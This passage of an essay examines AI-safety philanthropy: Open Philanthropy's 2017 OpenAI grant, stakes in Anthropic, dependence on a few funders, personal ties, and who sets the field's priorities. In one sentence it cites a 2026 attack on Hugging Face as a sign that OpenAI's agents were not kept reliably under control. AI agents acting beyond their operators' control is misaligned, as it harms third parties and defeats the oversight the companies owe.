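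How much the $30 million mattered therefore depends on what else OpenAI could have raised. Moskovitz pointed out that its original backers had promised up to $1 billion. But Musk, the best known of them, gave roughly $40 million, so the promise was probably less reliable than it sounded.

Even a slight acceleration of AI development could outweigh a lot of good work. Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that, as in the earlier hypothetical, each $10 million given lowers it by one in a million. A $30 million grant would then lower the risk by three in a million, and bringing dangerous AI forward by less than three hours would cancel that out. If Moskovitz is right that the grant slowed development, a delay of the same length would double the benefit. Nobody can estimate a 2017 grant's effect on the timing of dangerous AI to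 within several weeks, let alone three hours.

The defence also depends on Karnofsky's presence having changed something. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He added that the effect of one director is hard to establish and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. He recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, had been happy to have Open Philanthropy join but relaxed about whether it did. This supports the view that OpenAI did not need the money, and suggests that threatening to withdraw it would have given Open Philanthropy little power.

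OpenAI produced influential safety research. Campos and Schiff credit the group around Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano with bringing AI safety into mainstream academic research, partly through the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But the paper appeared before the grant, and both men were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the funding. The grant may have helped their later work, but it didn't bring them to OpenAI.

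Board influence had clear limits by 2023. Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days. Moskovitz later cited the episode as an example of how hard it is to remove a powerful person without conclusive evidence of wrongdoing.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised to review the partnership informally each year, and more thoroughly before any renewal, to assess whether it had led to concrete differences at OpenAI. That is still the right question. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI had not learned to keep its agents reliably under control, but OpenAI might have been more careless without its early safety staff. The public evidence supports Moskovitz's claim that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but it doesn't show whether the grant made OpenAI safer or faster.

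### Investing in Anthropic

After 2020, Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX bought stakes in the company. Unlike the OpenAI grant, these investments could make the donors richer if the company succeeded.

Supporters think a company whose leaders worry about catastrophe can study the most advanced systems and set an example for its competitors. They can point to "if-then" safety policies, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its models reach certain levels of danger. Anthropic helped develop these policies, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit METR. Campos and Schiff also think a 2023 statement on extinction risk had an impact partly because nearly all the heads of leading AI companies signed it. They think the field's unusual ties to industry helped it build such coalitions.

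The opposing charge is that donors paid for another competitor in the race they feared. Critics quoted in the same chapter call OpenAI and Anthropic the main culprits in speeding up AI, and doubt that the companies' safety research makes up for it. Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter contains some evidence that Anthropic has sped up AI. Berger wrote that AI progress seemed to have accelerated in recent months, and two of his examples were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model and its coding tool, Claude Code, which had helped to build another Anthropic product. He now considered continued fast progress the most likely outcome.

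Other investors might have funded Anthropic if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused. Moskovitz made the same argument about OpenAI. It is convincing for later rounds, when Anthropic had products and revenue, but weaker for 2021, when it had no product and early backers gave it time to develop one. Even then, its founders had led important work at OpenAI, so they would probably have raised money elsewhere, perhaps from people who cared less about safety.

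By 2026 Anthropic was both a major source of safety research and one of the companies setting the pace of AI development. The research counts as a gain if development would have been just as fast without the company. Anyone who thinks Anthropic pushed its rivals to move faster has to weigh the research against that acceleration, and there is no agreed way to do so.

Coefficient Giving now encourages some people to leave such companies. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a programme to find founders for new AI safety organisations. Its staff think many employees of the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

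### Dependence on a few funders

Small research fields can depend almost completely on one grantmaker's judgement. Campos and Schiff note that some promising approaches to AI safety have at most a few dozen people working on them. An approach that the main funder overlooks may never get far enough for anyone to learn whether it works. The collapse of FTX showed that funding can also disappear through no fault of the grantee.

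Policy groups have a further problem that Good Ventures can't solve by giving more, because their donors affect how politicians see them. Coefficient Giving explained that a right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and that a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.

It also avoids some subjects. Moskovitz thought these areas were generally valuable, but that funding them placed a burden on the whole movement as well as on him and Tuna. He gave the example of research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He feared it would make people think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He wanted a wider range of donors to share the burden.

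Organisations can find these decisions hard to interpret. A commenter on Muehlhauser's forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* recalled that Good Ventures had once accepted practically every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, so a rejection showed what the staff thought of a project. Since the relationship changed, a group without funding can't tell whether the staff doubted its work or Good Ventures didn't want to be associated with it.

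Personal ties add to the concern. When Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who were OpenAI researchers and also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. Berger's wife joined MATS, a longtime grantee, as a research manager in December 2025. The funder disclosed all this itself, so outsiders can allow for a possible bias, but they can't tell from the disclosures whether another funder would have made the same choice.

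Campos and Schiff compare the situation to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. They worry that such ties could stop the field's main organisations from funding work that AI companies would see as hostile. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake in the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic than the companies do. Smith nonetheless described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, from whom it may soon receive a great deal of money. That money would give its staff a stronger reason to avoid offending them.

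### Who chooses the priorities

Campos and Schiff also criticise the field for being led by an elite. Its early members described AI risk as a technical problem, which left the public with little to do. Animal and climate campaigners presented their causes as social problems from the start and recruited large numbers of people. Campos and Schiff cite Henry Spira, who won reforms from companies such as Revlon by threatening their reputations in public while negotiating with them in private. AI safety groups have had plenty of private access to companies but little public pressure to back it up.

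The field has also failed to make allies of many people in AI ethics, who work on bias, privacy and other present harms. Some of them consider talk of extinction a distraction, while some people in AI safety think present harms are minor compared with extinction. Both groups might support measures such as independent audits of AI systems, but they have often competed for money and attention instead.

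Berger defended private giving to unpopular causes in his interview with Smith. He thought philanthropy was well suited to "non-majoritarian" work, which has a strong ethical case but which most voters wouldn't support and no market would fund. His defence works well for malaria research or farm animal welfare, where a donor can do a lot without making decisions for everyone else.

It is less convincing when grants help to shape laws. Berger said experts trained with philanthropic money could later work for regulators, which he saw as a benefit because governments have struggled to keep such staff. A critic could say that a few rich people are choosing who will write the rules. Future generations can't vote, so someone has to represent their interests, but nobody elected Moskovitz and Tuna to do it. Legislators still have to pass any law these experts propose, which gives the public more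 control over policy grants than it had over the OpenAI board seat.

Coefficient Giving has responded to some of the criticism by looking for more donors. It has offered to match other donors' gifts to certain grantees, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she had always hoped Coefficient Giving would serve others as well. Coefficient Giving also welcomes independent advisers such as Longview, which may notice opportunities that its own staff miss.

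Its other recent changes give fewer people more responsibility. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, staff approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, twelve days after their first conversation about it. They argue that organisations need time to hire and grow, so money now is worth more than money in two years. Faster decisions make sense if dangerous AI is close, but they leave less opportunity for anyone to object.

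Larger grants can also deepen grantees' dependence. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year, $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving, more than twice what it received from the funder over the previous four years. Unless Epoch finds other donors by 2029, it will have a much larger staff whose jobs depend on Coefficient Giving renewing again.
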